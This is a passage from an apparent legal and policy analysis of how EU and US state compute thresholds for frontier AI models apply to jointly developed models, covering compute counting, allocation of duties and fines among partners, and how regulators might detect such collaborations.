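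Models in this range are also among the most likely to get an exemption. A provider can rebut the presumption of systemic risk by showing that its model's capabilities fall short of those of the most advanced models, a standard that rises as models improve. A provider with a total of 1.19 × 10²⁵ FLOP could notify the Commission and argue that its model is well behind. The provider must supply the evidence, and its duties continue until the Commission accepts the argument. Still, a company that expects to get an exemption has little reason to arrange its business around the one-third criterion.

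Partners with a joint development contract are harder to place. Each wants the model for itself, so neither may be working on the other's behalf in the usual sense. A footnote in the guidelines on who has modified a model suggests control over the model's weights as one piece of evidence. If B trains through a service that A runs and never receives the checkpoint, the work looks more like A's own. If A hands over the checkpoint and takes a share of B's revenue, it is less clear whose work it is. The definition by Casper and colleagues avoids this problem because the contract makes A and B one developer, whichever is working for the other.

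### What partners can leave out of the total

Whether a partner's work counts towards the threshold also depends on what the work was. Applied to help that A might give B, the European Commission's counting rules produce these results:

| A's contribution to B's model | Counts towards the model's total |
|---|---|
| a checkpoint that B continues training | yes |
| a separately trained model that B merges with its own | yes |
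| artificial training data that isn't public, including discarded samples | yes |
| artificial training data that anyone can obtain | no |
| training a teacher model | no |
| training a reward model, which scores the main model's answers during reinforcement learning | no |
| tests that don't improve the model | no |

Under the EU AI Act, the compute used to train each copy of a model therefore still counts after the copies are merged. If companies A and B each train a copy with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and average the parameters, the merged model's total is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and whoever markets it is the provider.

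Synthetic data can matter more under the European threshold than under the American one. Generating 10 trillion tokens with a 100-billion-parameter model takes about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth of the European threshold. If A generates these tokens, gives B the best tenth and keeps the data private, B has to count all of that compute. A could publish everything it generated so that B didn't have to count the compute, but competitors could then use the data too.

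The exclusion for teacher models leaves the widest gap. Suppose A trains a 300-billion-parameter teacher with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The teacher privately writes a trillion tokens for B, which takes another 6 × 10²³, and B trains a student on them with 3 × 10²⁴. The project has used 1.26 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the student's official total is:

3 × 10²⁴ + 6 × 10²³ = 3.6 × 10²⁴

Counting A and B as one developer wouldn't change that figure, because a company that trains both teacher and student can also leave the teacher out. To close this gap, the Commission would have to change which operations count.

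Selling the teacher's output to B looks like using a model internally to provide a service. If the teacher is above 10²⁵ FLOP, A would then have systemic-risk duties for it, even if A never released it. B's student could still fall outside those duties.

The treatment is less clear when the teacher's provider also makes the student. The Commission lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, and it prefers a broad view of what counts as a single model. It might treat a student that A distils from its own teacher, or that B distils on A's behalf, as a later stage of A's model. That is hard to reconcile with the rule that leaves the teacher's compute out of the student's total, and the guidelines don't explain how the two rules fit together.

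### Designating a model below the threshold

The Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as carrying systemic risk only if it concludes, using criteria in an annex to the Act, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The student model from the last example could qualify if it kept most of the teacher's abilities.

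Designation takes effect later than the threshold does, however. When the Commission designates a model for its abilities, the provider's extra duties begin only when the Commission informs it of the decision, so partners who really had stayed below 10²⁵ would have no extra duties before then. The Commission can also designate a model that passed the threshold without the provider reporting it, and in that case the duties date from the moment it passed. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

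The power also doesn't make a company a provider if it isn't one already. If B used 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and didn't count as a provider, the Commission would have to establish that B had changed the model significantly before imposing duties on it. The Commission might instead designate A's checkpoint, if that was capable enough by itself. A would then have to assess the risks of its own model, including foreseeable risks from smaller modifications by others. That would be a reasonable way to deal with one important model, but the Commission would have to examine each case separately.

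### Changes in 2026

The guidelines set out how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, but they aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. A court could decide that B is a provider at 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP because it developed and marketed a model, or that the one-third threshold is too strict. Until a court rules, companies will probably follow the guidelines, since the Commission would find it awkward to punish someone for relying on its own criterion.

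In May 2026, the publication page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still listed only the edition of 18 July 2025. A later legal update, Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, dates guidelines on the subject to 18 July 2026. The matching day and month suggest that the year is a mistake, not a sign of a new edition.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission planned to brief member states that September on an update to the threshold, and that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to reduce the burden on their companies. The Commission can change the figure by a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, without reopening the AI Act. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, but lists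 the criteria for systemic risk among the work it had given lower priority. In September 2026, the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, in *歐盟AI法規面臨競爭與企業出走壓力 智庫籲重審標準*, still gave the threshold as 10²⁵. It quoted Bertin Martens, a researcher at the think tank Bruegel, who expects hundreds of models to exceed it within a few years and wants the EU to reconsider it.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. The amendment delayed many rules for high-risk AI systems but left those for general-purpose models on schedule, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*. It also uses a test of common control to decide which authority supervises some AI systems. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Commission's AI Office has sole responsibility for supervising most systems built on a general-purpose model if the same provider made both, or if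 their providers belong to the same undertaking, which in EU law can include several companies under one owner. This rule doesn't make one subsidiary's compute count towards another's model, so two subsidiaries that divided a training run would still come under the rules on contractors, consortia and modifiers.

If the Commission raised its threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, the first example of A and B would allow a fair comparison of the European and American approaches. A's 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP would no longer give it systemic-risk duties. But B's 6 × 10²⁵ is far more than a third of A's figure, so B would be the provider of a model with 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This would be true even if B had downloaded the checkpoint from a stranger, in which case there might be no developer under California or New York law.

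## Which partner owes the duties and pays the penalties

If A and B count as one developer, it still isn't clear which company has to carry out the duties for their joint model. Suppose they are a group acting in concert under New York law. The group has to publish a report before releasing the model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. But the group may have no staff or bank account of its own, so someone at A or B has to write the report, and one of the companies has to pay the penalty if nobody does.

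A legislature could put all the duties on one lead partner, let the partners divide them by task, or make every partner liable for everything. Casper and colleagues' definition doesn't settle which.

### One lead partner

With a lead partner, the regulator has one company to contact and one set of documents to read. Compliance also costs less, because only one company has to learn the law in detail. The European Commission's guidelines come close to this approach when they treat a consortium's coordinator as the provider.

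However, if A and B set up a small coordinating company with no assets and make it the lead, a regulator could fine it and never collect. A law could prevent this by requiring the lead to have supplied a large share of the compute, or by requiring the other partners to guarantee its fines.

A wealthy lead may still lack access to its partners' systems. Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. According to Morrison Foerster, California and New York have no such requirement. The auditor must be able to see all the materials it reasonably needs. If B is the lead, those materials could include A's training records, which B may never have seen. A law could require every partner to open its records directly to the auditor, so A wouldn't have to show them to B. Illinois already lets developers restrict note-taking and copying during an audit.

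### Duties divided by task

Dividing the duties assigns each one to the company best placed to perform it. A could protect its checkpoint from theft, B could test the finished model, and whichever company sells the model could publish the report.

When partners divide the duties, they may leave some unassigned. Suppose A tests its checkpoint for knowledge of biological weapons and finds little. B's further training then teaches the model a lot of biology, but B assumes that A has dealt with that risk and tests the finished model only for hacking skills. Each company has done its task, but neither has tested the finished model for knowledge of biological weapons. One remedy is a default rule that all the partners owe any duty their agreement doesn't assign.

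Deadlines cause a similar problem. New York and Illinois give a developer 72 hours to report a serious incident after it learns enough to reasonably believe that one occurred. If partner A's engineers learn of an incident on Monday and tell partner B on Friday, B can report it at once and still be late, because the group arguably knew on Monday. The law could require whichever partner discovers an incident to report it, and accept one partner's report for all of them.

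### Full liability for every partner

If every partner is fully liable, the regulator can collect from whichever one has money. The partners also have a good reason to check each other's work, and they gain nothing by appointing a lead without assets.

Holding each partner liable for the whole fine is hard on small partners. A university laboratory that supplied 5% of the compute could owe the entire fine for a mistake by a company a thousand times its size, so it might refuse to take part. A law could limit each partner's liability to its share of the compute, but if the company with the other 95% went bankrupt, the state would collect only 5% of the fine. Letting the laboratory recover money from the partner at fault would not reduce what the state can collect, and it would protect the laboratory as long as that partner can pay.

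### How EU data protection law divides responsibility

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets organisations divide their duties but holds each of them fully liable. Its duties fall mainly on "controllers", the organisations that decide why and how to process personal data. The DPO Centre's *Article 26* reproduces the rule that organisations making these decisions together are joint controllers and must agree openly on who does what. Covington's *Navigating the increasing complexity of controller to controller terms* (2026) explains that they can become joint controllers through a common decision or "converging decisions" that are closely linked. This would resemble a test for acting in concert more than one that depends on a contract.

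The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection regulators, lists what the division of duties should cover, including security, reporting data breaches, assessing risks, using contractors and dealing with the authorities. Nearly all of these would also be useful headings in an agreement between A and B.

Under *Article 26*, the people whose data the companies hold can exercise their rights against any of the joint controllers, whatever the companies' agreement provides. They can also see the essence of that agreement. A similar AI rule would let a regulator demand a missing safety report from either A or B, even if their contract assigned the report to B.

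Under Article 82(4), each controller responsible for the damage is liable for all of it, so that victims can get full compensation. Suppose A and B jointly run a service that leaks customers' data and causes €10 million of damage, with A responsible for 70% and B for 30%. The customers can recover the whole €10 million from B, which can then claim €7 million from A. If A is bankrupt, B bears the loss instead of the customers. A controller that can prove it was not in any way responsible owes nothing.

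This comparison is limited because compensation and fines have different purposes. The New York and Illinois laws don't let victims sue for violations. Instead, the states collect fines to punish and deter, so it matters more who was at fault. The CJEU, the EU's highest court, considered fines and joint control in *Case C‑683/21* (2023), a dispute over a mobile app, including the requirement that an infringement be intentional or negligent.

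Still, the GDPR's combination seems better than any one of the three allocations alone. A and B could divide the work and name a contact, while the regulator could require either partner to complete an unfinished task. Each partner would be fully liable for fines unless it proved that it did its own part and could not reasonably have prevented the failure.

### Safety rules for one firm or both

How a law allocates duties can also affect how much work each partner does on safety. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, studied this with a game-theoretic model of two firms. One firm builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist adapts it for customers. A regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for one or both firms, and the firms then agree on how to share the revenue. The general-purpose firm raises safety from zero to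 β₀, and the specialist raises it further, to β₁. In the simplest version, safety is the only feature of the product, and their profits are:

general-purpose firm: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

specialist: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here δ is the general-purpose firm's share of the revenue, r is the revenue from each unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ set the cost of safety work. The squares mean that each further improvement costs more than the last. Either firm can abandon the project if that firm would lose money, and then both get nothing.

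The table gives the results of these equations when r, c₀ and c₁ are all 1 and the firms share revenue equally.

| Minimum safety | β₀ | Final safety, β₁ | General-purpose firm's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1 for the specialist only | 0.29 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the general-purpose firm, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

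A safety minimum that applies only to the specialist can make the product less safe than no rule would. With a minimum of 0.49, the general-purpose firm knows that the specialist must reach that level anyway, so it stops working on safety, and the product is slightly less safe. With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect, and at the lower end the product is about a quarter less safe. A minimum of 1 makes the product safer, but the general-purpose firm takes all the profit.

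When the rule sets a suitable minimum of safety work for both firms, the product is safer and both earn more. Without the rule, each firm would like the other to do more safety work but can't rely on its promise to do so.

Laufer and colleagues prove that these effects aren't limited to one set of numbers. With this type of cost, whenever both firms get part of the revenue, some weak minimum for the specialist alone reduces safety, and some pair of slightly higher minimums for both firms increases both profits. Both effects also appeared in nearly 50,000 simulated games in which the firms also chose how well the product performed.

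The model assumes that safety is a single number, that customers pay for it and that nobody can break the rules. In it, a weak rule can backfire only if the general-purpose firm would otherwise have done some safety work. Also, American laws mostly require companies to publish plans and report incidents rather than reach a minimum level of safety. The study therefore doesn't show that naming B as the lead would make A and B's AI model less safe, but it does give a reason to keep some duties on A, which might otherwise leave all the safety work to B. It doesn't address how partners should share a fine, since its firms always comply or give up.

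### What the fines are

The maximum fines in the three American states are nearly the same, and much lower than in the EU.

| Law | Maximum fine | Who can receive it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | the model's provider |
| SB 53, California | $1 million per violation | large frontier developers |
| RAISE Act, New York | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | large frontier developers |
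| SB 315, Illinois | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | large frontier developers |

New York's maximum fines were $10 million and $30 million until an amendment lowered them, according to Morrison Foerster. California's maximum fell from $10 million to $1 million while the bill was in the legislature, according to a California State Assembly analysis. At Jack Clark's rate, a $1 million fine is about 1% of the cost of training A and B's model.

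Frontier developers below the $500 million revenue threshold have some duties, but the state can't impose these fines on them. If the state doesn't add their revenues together, A and B could have duties as a group without facing any of the fines in the table.

None of the three state laws explains how a fine applies to a group. If A and B count as one person and fail to publish one report, that looks like a single violation, with a maximum fine of $1 million between them. If each also counts as a large frontier developer on its own, the state might seek $1 million from each. A group formed for a new model could also claim that its first violation carries the lower maximum, even if both members had broken the law before. A law could prevent this by counting the members' earlier violations.

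The New York State Legislature included a clause that lets a large developer argue that another person or factor was responsible for harm from a catastrophic risk or safety incident. Partner A could use this clause to blame partner B for the harm, but it doesn't clearly excuse A if the group never filed a required report.

New York and Illinois also set a fine of $1,000 a day for developing or operating a model without filing a required disclosure statement. The fine applies to "any person", so a state might use it against individual partners. But the model must be a "large frontier model", a term neither law defines.

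In the EU, the maximum fine can depend heavily on which partner coordinates. Suppose a laboratory has a turnover of €40 million and its partner €20 billion. If the laboratory is the sole provider, the maximum is €15 million. If the partner is, the maximum is 3% of its turnover, or €600 million. The Commission's guidelines don't appear to explain whether it could collect a coordinator's fine from the other members. If the laboratory were fully liable for the larger fine, it could lose fifteen years of revenue. Limits on a small partner's liability therefore matter much more in the EU than in the US, where a $3 million fine would cost the laboratory about a month's revenue.

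### Partners who join late or leave early

Companies often change their plans during a project. Suppose A and B intend to use 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but decide halfway through to use 1.3 × 10²⁶. The definitions in New York and California cover a developer that "intends to use" enough compute, so the duties can begin when A and B make that decision, before they have used 10²⁶ FLOP. The EU's two-week notification period also begins when the provider learns that the model will pass the EU threshold. If B alone decides to extend the training, A may not know, so the law should require B to notify both A and the regulator.

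When A gives B a checkpoint, neither has to publish a release report. SB 53 doesn't count giving a model to another party as deployment if the main purpose is development or evaluation. New York has the same exception. The report is due when the partners offer the finished model to customers.

A late partner can put the project over the threshold with a small contribution. If A and B have used 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and C joins with another 2 × 10²⁵, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, of which C supplied 18%. All three should have duties from then on, but it would be unfair to fine C for something A and B failed to do before it joined. C would need A and B's test results and incident records, since it would now share responsibility for a model it hadn't seen.

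Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, host or license others' models aren't frontier developers in New York. This could exclude a company that joins only to sell or host the finished model, though it might still count as part of the group if it had planned the model with the others.

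Large developers in New York and Illinois must renew their disclosure statements when a model changes owner or the reported information changes materially. A new partner should usually count as a material change, because it changes which companies make up the developer. But the required contents include owners but not contractual partners. The state agencies can ask for more information, so they could have developers name each partner and its share of the compute.

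Under the Illinois General Assembly's act, a developer that becomes large has 90 days before the annual audit duty begins, and that duty doesn't apply to anyone before 2028. If a rich partner joined and its revenue counted towards the group's total, the partners would have those 90 days to arrange access for an auditor.

A partner may also leave with a copy of the checkpoint. Suppose A and B have trained a model together with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and then separate. A continues with 3 × 10²⁵ and B with 1 × 10²⁵:

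A's model: 8 × 10²⁵ + 3 × 10²⁵ = 1.1 × 10²⁶

B's model: 8 × 10²⁵ + 1 × 10²⁵ = 9 × 10²⁵

A sensible rule would count all the shared training toward both models but would not count A's later training toward B's model. A would have duties for its model, and B's model would stay below the threshold. If the joint model passed 10²⁶ before the partners separated, each should keep the duties for its copy. Copying a checkpoint doesn't clearly transfer ownership, so the law should list a partner's departure as a separate reason to renew the disclosure statement.

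Someone also has to be responsible for the partners' records after the project ends. Illinois requires large developers to keep an unredacted audit report for as long as the model is deployed and for five years afterwards. If the group breaks up, each partner that still uses the model should have to keep a copy.

### When a partner's compute is secret

Partners can't notify anyone on time if neither knows the joint total. A may want to hide its compute from B because the figure reveals how efficiently A trains its models. But when B receives a checkpoint, it can usually count the parameters, so it needs only the number of training tokens to estimate A's compute with the 6PD formula. B would still need to ask about other compute that counts, such as the compute used to generate private training data.

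A could also give B an upper limit instead of an exact figure. If A promises that it used no more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, B can use 6 × 10²⁵ and know that the total is below 10²⁶. If A's limit is too high for B to rule out passing the threshold, the companies could assume that the duties apply.

Otherwise, A and B could each give their figures to an independent auditor, who would tell them only whether the total exceeds 10²⁶. If B used 6 × 10²⁵ and learned that the total was over the threshold, it could work out that A used more than 4 × 10²⁵, but not the exact number or how A trained the model.

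California's Department of Technology could address this in its yearly recommendations on the law's definitions. It has to consider whether a person can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify this. The department could recommend that partners exchange compute figures, or give them to an auditor, before they start work on a joint model.

A partner that receives a false figure should also have some protection. If A claims to have used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP when it used 7 × 10²⁵, B could reasonably believe their model is below the threshold. The state laws excuse reasonable, good-faith statements about catastrophic risk, but they have no similar exception for failing to file a report. B could ask for a smaller fine because its violation was less serious. A clearer rule would fine A instead of B, provided that B had asked for the figure and had no good reason to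 doubt it.

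## Finding and proving a collaboration

Counting A and B as one developer has no effect unless a regulator finds out about their joint model. A trained the checkpoint with 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and B continued with another 6 × 10²⁵. New York would have to learn that both companies worked on the model, prove that they shared a common plan, and show that together they used more than 10²⁶ FLOP before it could apply its law to them. Evidence for one of these points may be useless for the others. For example, a press release can reveal a partnership without giving compute figures, and a data centre's records can show exactly how long A's chips ran without mentioning B.

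How hard it is to prove the legal tie depends on how the law defines a developer. Under the contract test that Casper and colleagues propose, companies can check whether they count as one developer by reading what they have signed, but partners have a reason to leave their agreement unwritten. If the law also covers companies acting in concert, the regulator has to infer a plan from their behaviour. A plan is harder to prove than a contract, and honest companies would find it harder to predict whether the law will count them together.

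Even so, most large collaborations will probably produce documents, because A would have trouble suing for its share of the revenue under an unwritten deal. The regulator's main difficulty may be knowing whom to ask for the documents.

### Accounts, training logs and payments

Casper and colleagues propose that developers produce an itemised report of their compute, justifying every estimate and exemption, much as companies file accounts with financial regulators. They suggest that regulators publish templates, estimation methods and tolerable margins of error. None of the three American state laws requires such a report. The EU's AI Act requires providers to record a model's training compute in its technical documentation, which the European Commission can request.

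For a joint model, these reports would be most useful if they listed every unfinished model that a company sent to or received from another, though the paper doesn't propose this. If B listed one from A that was missing from A's report, the regulator would know to ask about the omission.

But A and B might not file anything if each thought it was below the threshold. A legislature could address this by setting a lower threshold for reporting than for the other duties. When n companies together use more than 10²⁶ FLOP, at least one must have used more than 10²⁶/n. A reporting threshold of 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would therefore cover at least one member of any such group of up to four companies.

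Partners also have to count compute in the same way. Casper and colleagues criticise guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, for leaving out discarded branches of development. Suppose two partners each use 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on the final model and 1.5 × 10²⁵ on versions they discard. Their total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ if they count everything and 8 × 10²⁵ if they follow the Forum's guidelines.

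An auditor could check some of these figures against the training logs. A new model starts out guessing, so with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens its cross-entropy loss starts at about ln(100,000) ≈ 11.5. A large trained model's loss is closer to 2. If B's log began near 2, B almost certainly started from an already trained model. The auditor couldn't tell from the log alone who had trained that model or on what terms B had obtained it.

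Payments can help answer those questions. Casper and colleagues recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute, partly because a company may not know how much compute a supplier used but will know what it paid. A payment of $60 million from B to A shortly before the hand-over would be a strong sign of a deal, but it wouldn't show whether B had bought a product or financed a joint project. B might also have made no early payment if A had agreed to take a share of later revenue.

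### Audits and registration

Illinois requires independent audits starting in January 2028. Morrison Foerster describes them as checking compliance with the law's rules on safety frameworks. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, describes them more broadly, as covering the developer's internal controls and its obligations under the act. Under the broader description, an auditor could reasonably ask how a developer calculated its compute and who else had trained the model. Neither account mentions a duty to look for partners.

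If A and B each claim not to be a large frontier developer, neither has to hire an auditor. An audit is more likely to uncover their collaboration if A already qualifies as a large frontier developer because of another model, since the auditor might notice that A used 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP on a checkpoint that went to B.

New York's registration system has the same weakness. Large developers must register by 1 January 2027 through a portal that the state opened in the autumn of 2026. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, as reproduced by Public.Law, requires a privately held developer to list everyone who holds a stake of at least 5% or held one in the previous five years. A publicly traded developer must list only owners of at least 50%. A partner that owned 20% of a laboratory would therefore be listed only if the laboratory was privately held.

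The New York State Legislature left compute totals and contractual partners off the form. Unless the state's AI office adds them, the disclosures would provide no evidence against A and B, which have no stake in each other.

Companies also have to decide for themselves whether they qualify. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* advises them to write a memorandum recording their compute assumptions, their affiliates' revenue and any exceptions they rely on. The memorandum could later help a regulator establish what a company knew. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, the state may take action against companies that fail to register, though a spokesperson wouldn't explain how.

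### Employees and competitors

Employees may be the best source of evidence about an unwritten plan. An engineer at B might know that A had promised a checkpoint by March and that both companies had agreed on the data for the later training. But the engineer might not know how much compute A had used, so the regulator would still need records.

Illinois will protect some of these employees from retaliation when its law takes effect in January 2027. Morrison Foerster explains that the protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. They can report a violation of the act as well as a danger to the public. A safety researcher at B would qualify if B was a frontier developer, but a contract lawyer or an engineer who only maintained the chips might not. If B wasn't a frontier developer, none of its employees would be protected.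 A legislature could extend the protection to anyone who reasonably believes their employer is part of a joint developer.

California has whistleblower protections for frontier developers' employees, while New York's amended bill has none. In the EU, the Commission's AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool and a channel for complaints. Companies that build products on someone else's model also have a legal right to complain about the model's provider. Such a company might notice that one provider's new model behaved remarkably like another's, but it would seldom know about any contract between the two providers.

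### Cloud records

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes using cloud companies' records to find developers that divide or disguise training to avoid regulation. Cloud companies know which chips a customer reserved, for how long, and how much data entered and left the data centre. They also check customers' identities for billing, but they generally don't see customers' code or training data.

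The proposal assumes that fewer than ten cloud companies can host the largest training runs and that they report large jobs to one another or to a central body. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that such reporting is only partly in place. Without it, each company may see only part of a training run. Suppose A rents computing from two cloud companies and B uses its own data centre:

| Who holds the record | What it covers | Share of the joint model |
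|---|---|---|
| First cloud company | 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP by A | 31% |
| Second cloud company | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP by A | 23% |
| B | 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in its own data centre | 46% |

A central body could add up A's two jobs if both cloud companies used the same identifier for A. The identifier could replace A's name to protect privacy, as Seferis and Fist suggest. But the total would be only 7 × 10²⁵. B's data centre might not report to anyone, and even if it did, the central body would have no reason to add B's compute to A's.

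Identity checks can link several accounts to one customer, but A and B are different customers. The regulator also can't assume that companies are working together just because their combined compute exceeds the threshold. If 20 companies each used between 5 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, all 190 possible pairs would exceed it.

Network traffic might narrow the search. Partners that merge their work throughout training have to exchange updates repeatedly, which could leave a regular pattern, but in successive training, A may need to send B only one checkpoint. In either case, a regulator might infer from the traffic that two jobs are connected, but couldn't use it to prove what the companies had agreed. Cloud records are therefore most useful for measuring compute after the regulator has identified the partners from other evidence.

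### The EU's information requests

The European Commission has the strongest powers now in force, which it gained on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information later that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

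According to Mondaq, some of the requests concerned security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported in October that the recipients included Chinese companies and that the Commission was reviewing the replies. The Commission hasn't named the companies, and a request doesn't mean it has found a violation. None of these accounts mentions questions about joint development or whose compute a company had counted.

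The official text in the European Commission's *Article 91* lets the Commission request information from "the provider" of a model and names no other party, which could cause difficulties in a case about a collaboration. If B is the provider, the Commission can ask for anything it needs to assess B's compliance, which could well include a contract with A. But it isn't clear that the Commission can demand A's own records if A never placed a model on the EU market. A consortium can't avoid a request by arguing that it isn't a legal entity, because the people authorised to represent it have to answer.

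The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, under *Article 92* of the AI Act. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to request access to the model's parameters, its source code and the computers that host it. Experts with the parameters could count them for the 6PD formula and look for signs that B's model came from A's checkpoint. They would still need the number of training tokens to calculate the compute, and evidence of the companies' dealings to prove a common plan.

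According to Mondaq, the AI Office has broader powers over some AI systems, meaning products built on a model. For those systems, it can interview people and inspect a company's premises. The Office probably could not use these powers simply to find out who trained the underlying model.

The Commission has time to investigate because it can impose a fine up to five years after a violation, or after a continuing violation ends. A request for information restarts this period, normally up to a limit of ten years. The long period helps if a collaboration is discovered only when the partners fall out.

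As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that any regulator had used its powers to investigate whether several companies should count as one developer. The table compares what each source could contribute.

| Source | Reveals the collaboration | Proves the tie | Measures joint compute | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itemised compute reports | if they name partners | partly | yes | proposal |
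| Illinois audits | by chance | partly | partly | from 2028 |
| Ownership disclosures in New York and Illinois | only through shared owners | ownership only | no | from January 2027 |
| Employees | yes | often | seldom | protected in California now and in Illinois from 2027; EU tool open |
| Cloud records | sometimes | no | partly | providers hold them but share few |
| EU information requests | if the Commission already has a suspect | yes | yes | in force since August 2026 |

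### Investors who act as a group

American securities law has dealt with a similar problem since 1968. An investor who acquires more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares has to disclose it. To stop allies from avoiding this by splitting their purchases, the law treats investors as one person when they act as a group to acquire, hold or dispose of shares. Three allies who buy 2% each therefore have to disclose their combined 6%.

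In *Morales v. Quintel* (2001), a federal appeals court in New York held that the group's agreement can be informal and unwritten, and that circumstantial evidence can prove it. Courts consider whether the investors had worked together before, what they said to one another, and whether they bought shares soon after talking.

In 2008, a trial judge used this kind of evidence in a dispute over the railway company CSX, finding that two hedge funds had formed a group based on their earlier relationship, their conversations and the similar pattern of their investments. The appeals court sent the case back in 2011 for a more precise finding on whether the funds had agreed about shares they would actually own, since they also held financial contracts tied to the share price. In *Hallwood v. Gotham* (2002), the same appeals court upheld a finding that investors who had talked and bought into the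 same business were not a group. The trial judge had believed that each acted for its own reasons.

A regulator could look for similar evidence about A and B. If B reserved chips and wrote software for A's model before A had shown the model to anyone else, B probably knew A's plans. Messages about who would train on which data would be stronger evidence. The CSX case also suggests that the regulator should have to prove an agreement about the particular model, not just a general friendship between the companies. New York's phrase "group of persons acting in concert" is close enough to the securities rule that a court might consult these cases, though they wouldn't bind it.

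Securities law has some advantages over the AI laws for proving that parties worked together. Brokers record every trade, so the timing is seldom in doubt. The company whose shares the investors are buying can also sue, as CSX and Hallwood did, and obtain documents and testimony through the court. New York and Illinois don't allow private lawsuits under their AI laws, so the state would have to find the evidence itself.

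Investors who form a group mainly have to file a disclosure, while companies that count as one AI developer may have to write safety plans and, in Illinois, pay for audits. Courts might therefore want stronger evidence before inferring an agreement between AI companies than between investors.

### Dividing cash deposits

Seferis and Fist compare dividing compute to "structuring" in finance, where people divide large payments to avoid a report. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. Two legal rules protect this threshold, and only one depends on the customer's intent.

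Banks have to add together cash deposits made on the same day if they know the deposits are by or for the same person. A shop that deposits $6,000 in the morning and $7,000 in the afternoon triggers a report, whatever its reasons. It is also a crime to divide transactions to evade the report, even if they are spread over several banks and several days, and even if the money is honestly earned.

The Supreme Court considered what intent this crime requires in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994). A gambler who owed a casino $160,000 had gone from bank to bank buying cheques for less than $10,000 each. The court overturned his conviction because the jury hadn't had to find that he knew this was illegal. Congress changed the law the same year. Prosecutors now have to prove only that a person knew about the report and divided the money to avoid it. They often infer this from a pattern of transactions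 just below $10,000.

Such patterns can be misleading. The Internal Revenue Service seized money from small businesses that made frequent deposits below the reporting threshold, and some of those deposits turned out to have innocent explanations. In 2014 the agency announced that it would normally stop seizing such money if it came from a legal source, and Congress put a similar limit into law in 2019. A company that stops training at 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP may also have an innocent reason, such as an exhausted budget.

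### Partners with good reasons to divide the work

Companies often have good reasons to split the development of a model, whereas people rarely have a business reason to split a cash deposit. One company may have the chips and the other the data, or neither may be able to afford the whole project. If a law combined their compute only when they intended to avoid the threshold, the companies could produce honest emails about sharing costs, and the regulator would probably lose the case.

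An AI law would do better to follow the banks' rule for adding up deposits, which doesn't depend on motive. Similarly, securities law requires investors to share a purpose concerning the shares, but nobody has to prove that they wanted to avoid disclosure. A common plan to develop the model would be enough to count A's and B's compute together. Intent to evade the law would affect only the penalty, for example if the partners had hidden their agreement or falsified their records.

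The comparison with banking is weaker for identifying the parties. A bank usually adds up one customer's deposits, which it can see in its own records. A regulator that wants to add A's compute to B's first has to prove that the two are collaborating. The securities cases are more useful for that.

### Totals close to the threshold

Compute figures are often estimates, unlike dollar amounts and shares, which are exact. The European Commission says in its guidelines that training compute is reasonably straightforward for providers to estimate, and it accepts a margin of 30%. Collaborations complicate this because each partner's estimate may be wrong by a different amount.

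Suppose A and B honestly report 7 × 10²⁵ and 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, each with a possible error of 30%. If both overestimated or underestimated by the full amount, the true total could lie anywhere in this range:

lowest: 0.7 × (7 × 10²⁵ + 6 × 10²⁵) = 9.1 × 10²⁵

highest: 1.3 × (7 × 10²⁵ + 6 × 10²⁵) = 1.69 × 10²⁶

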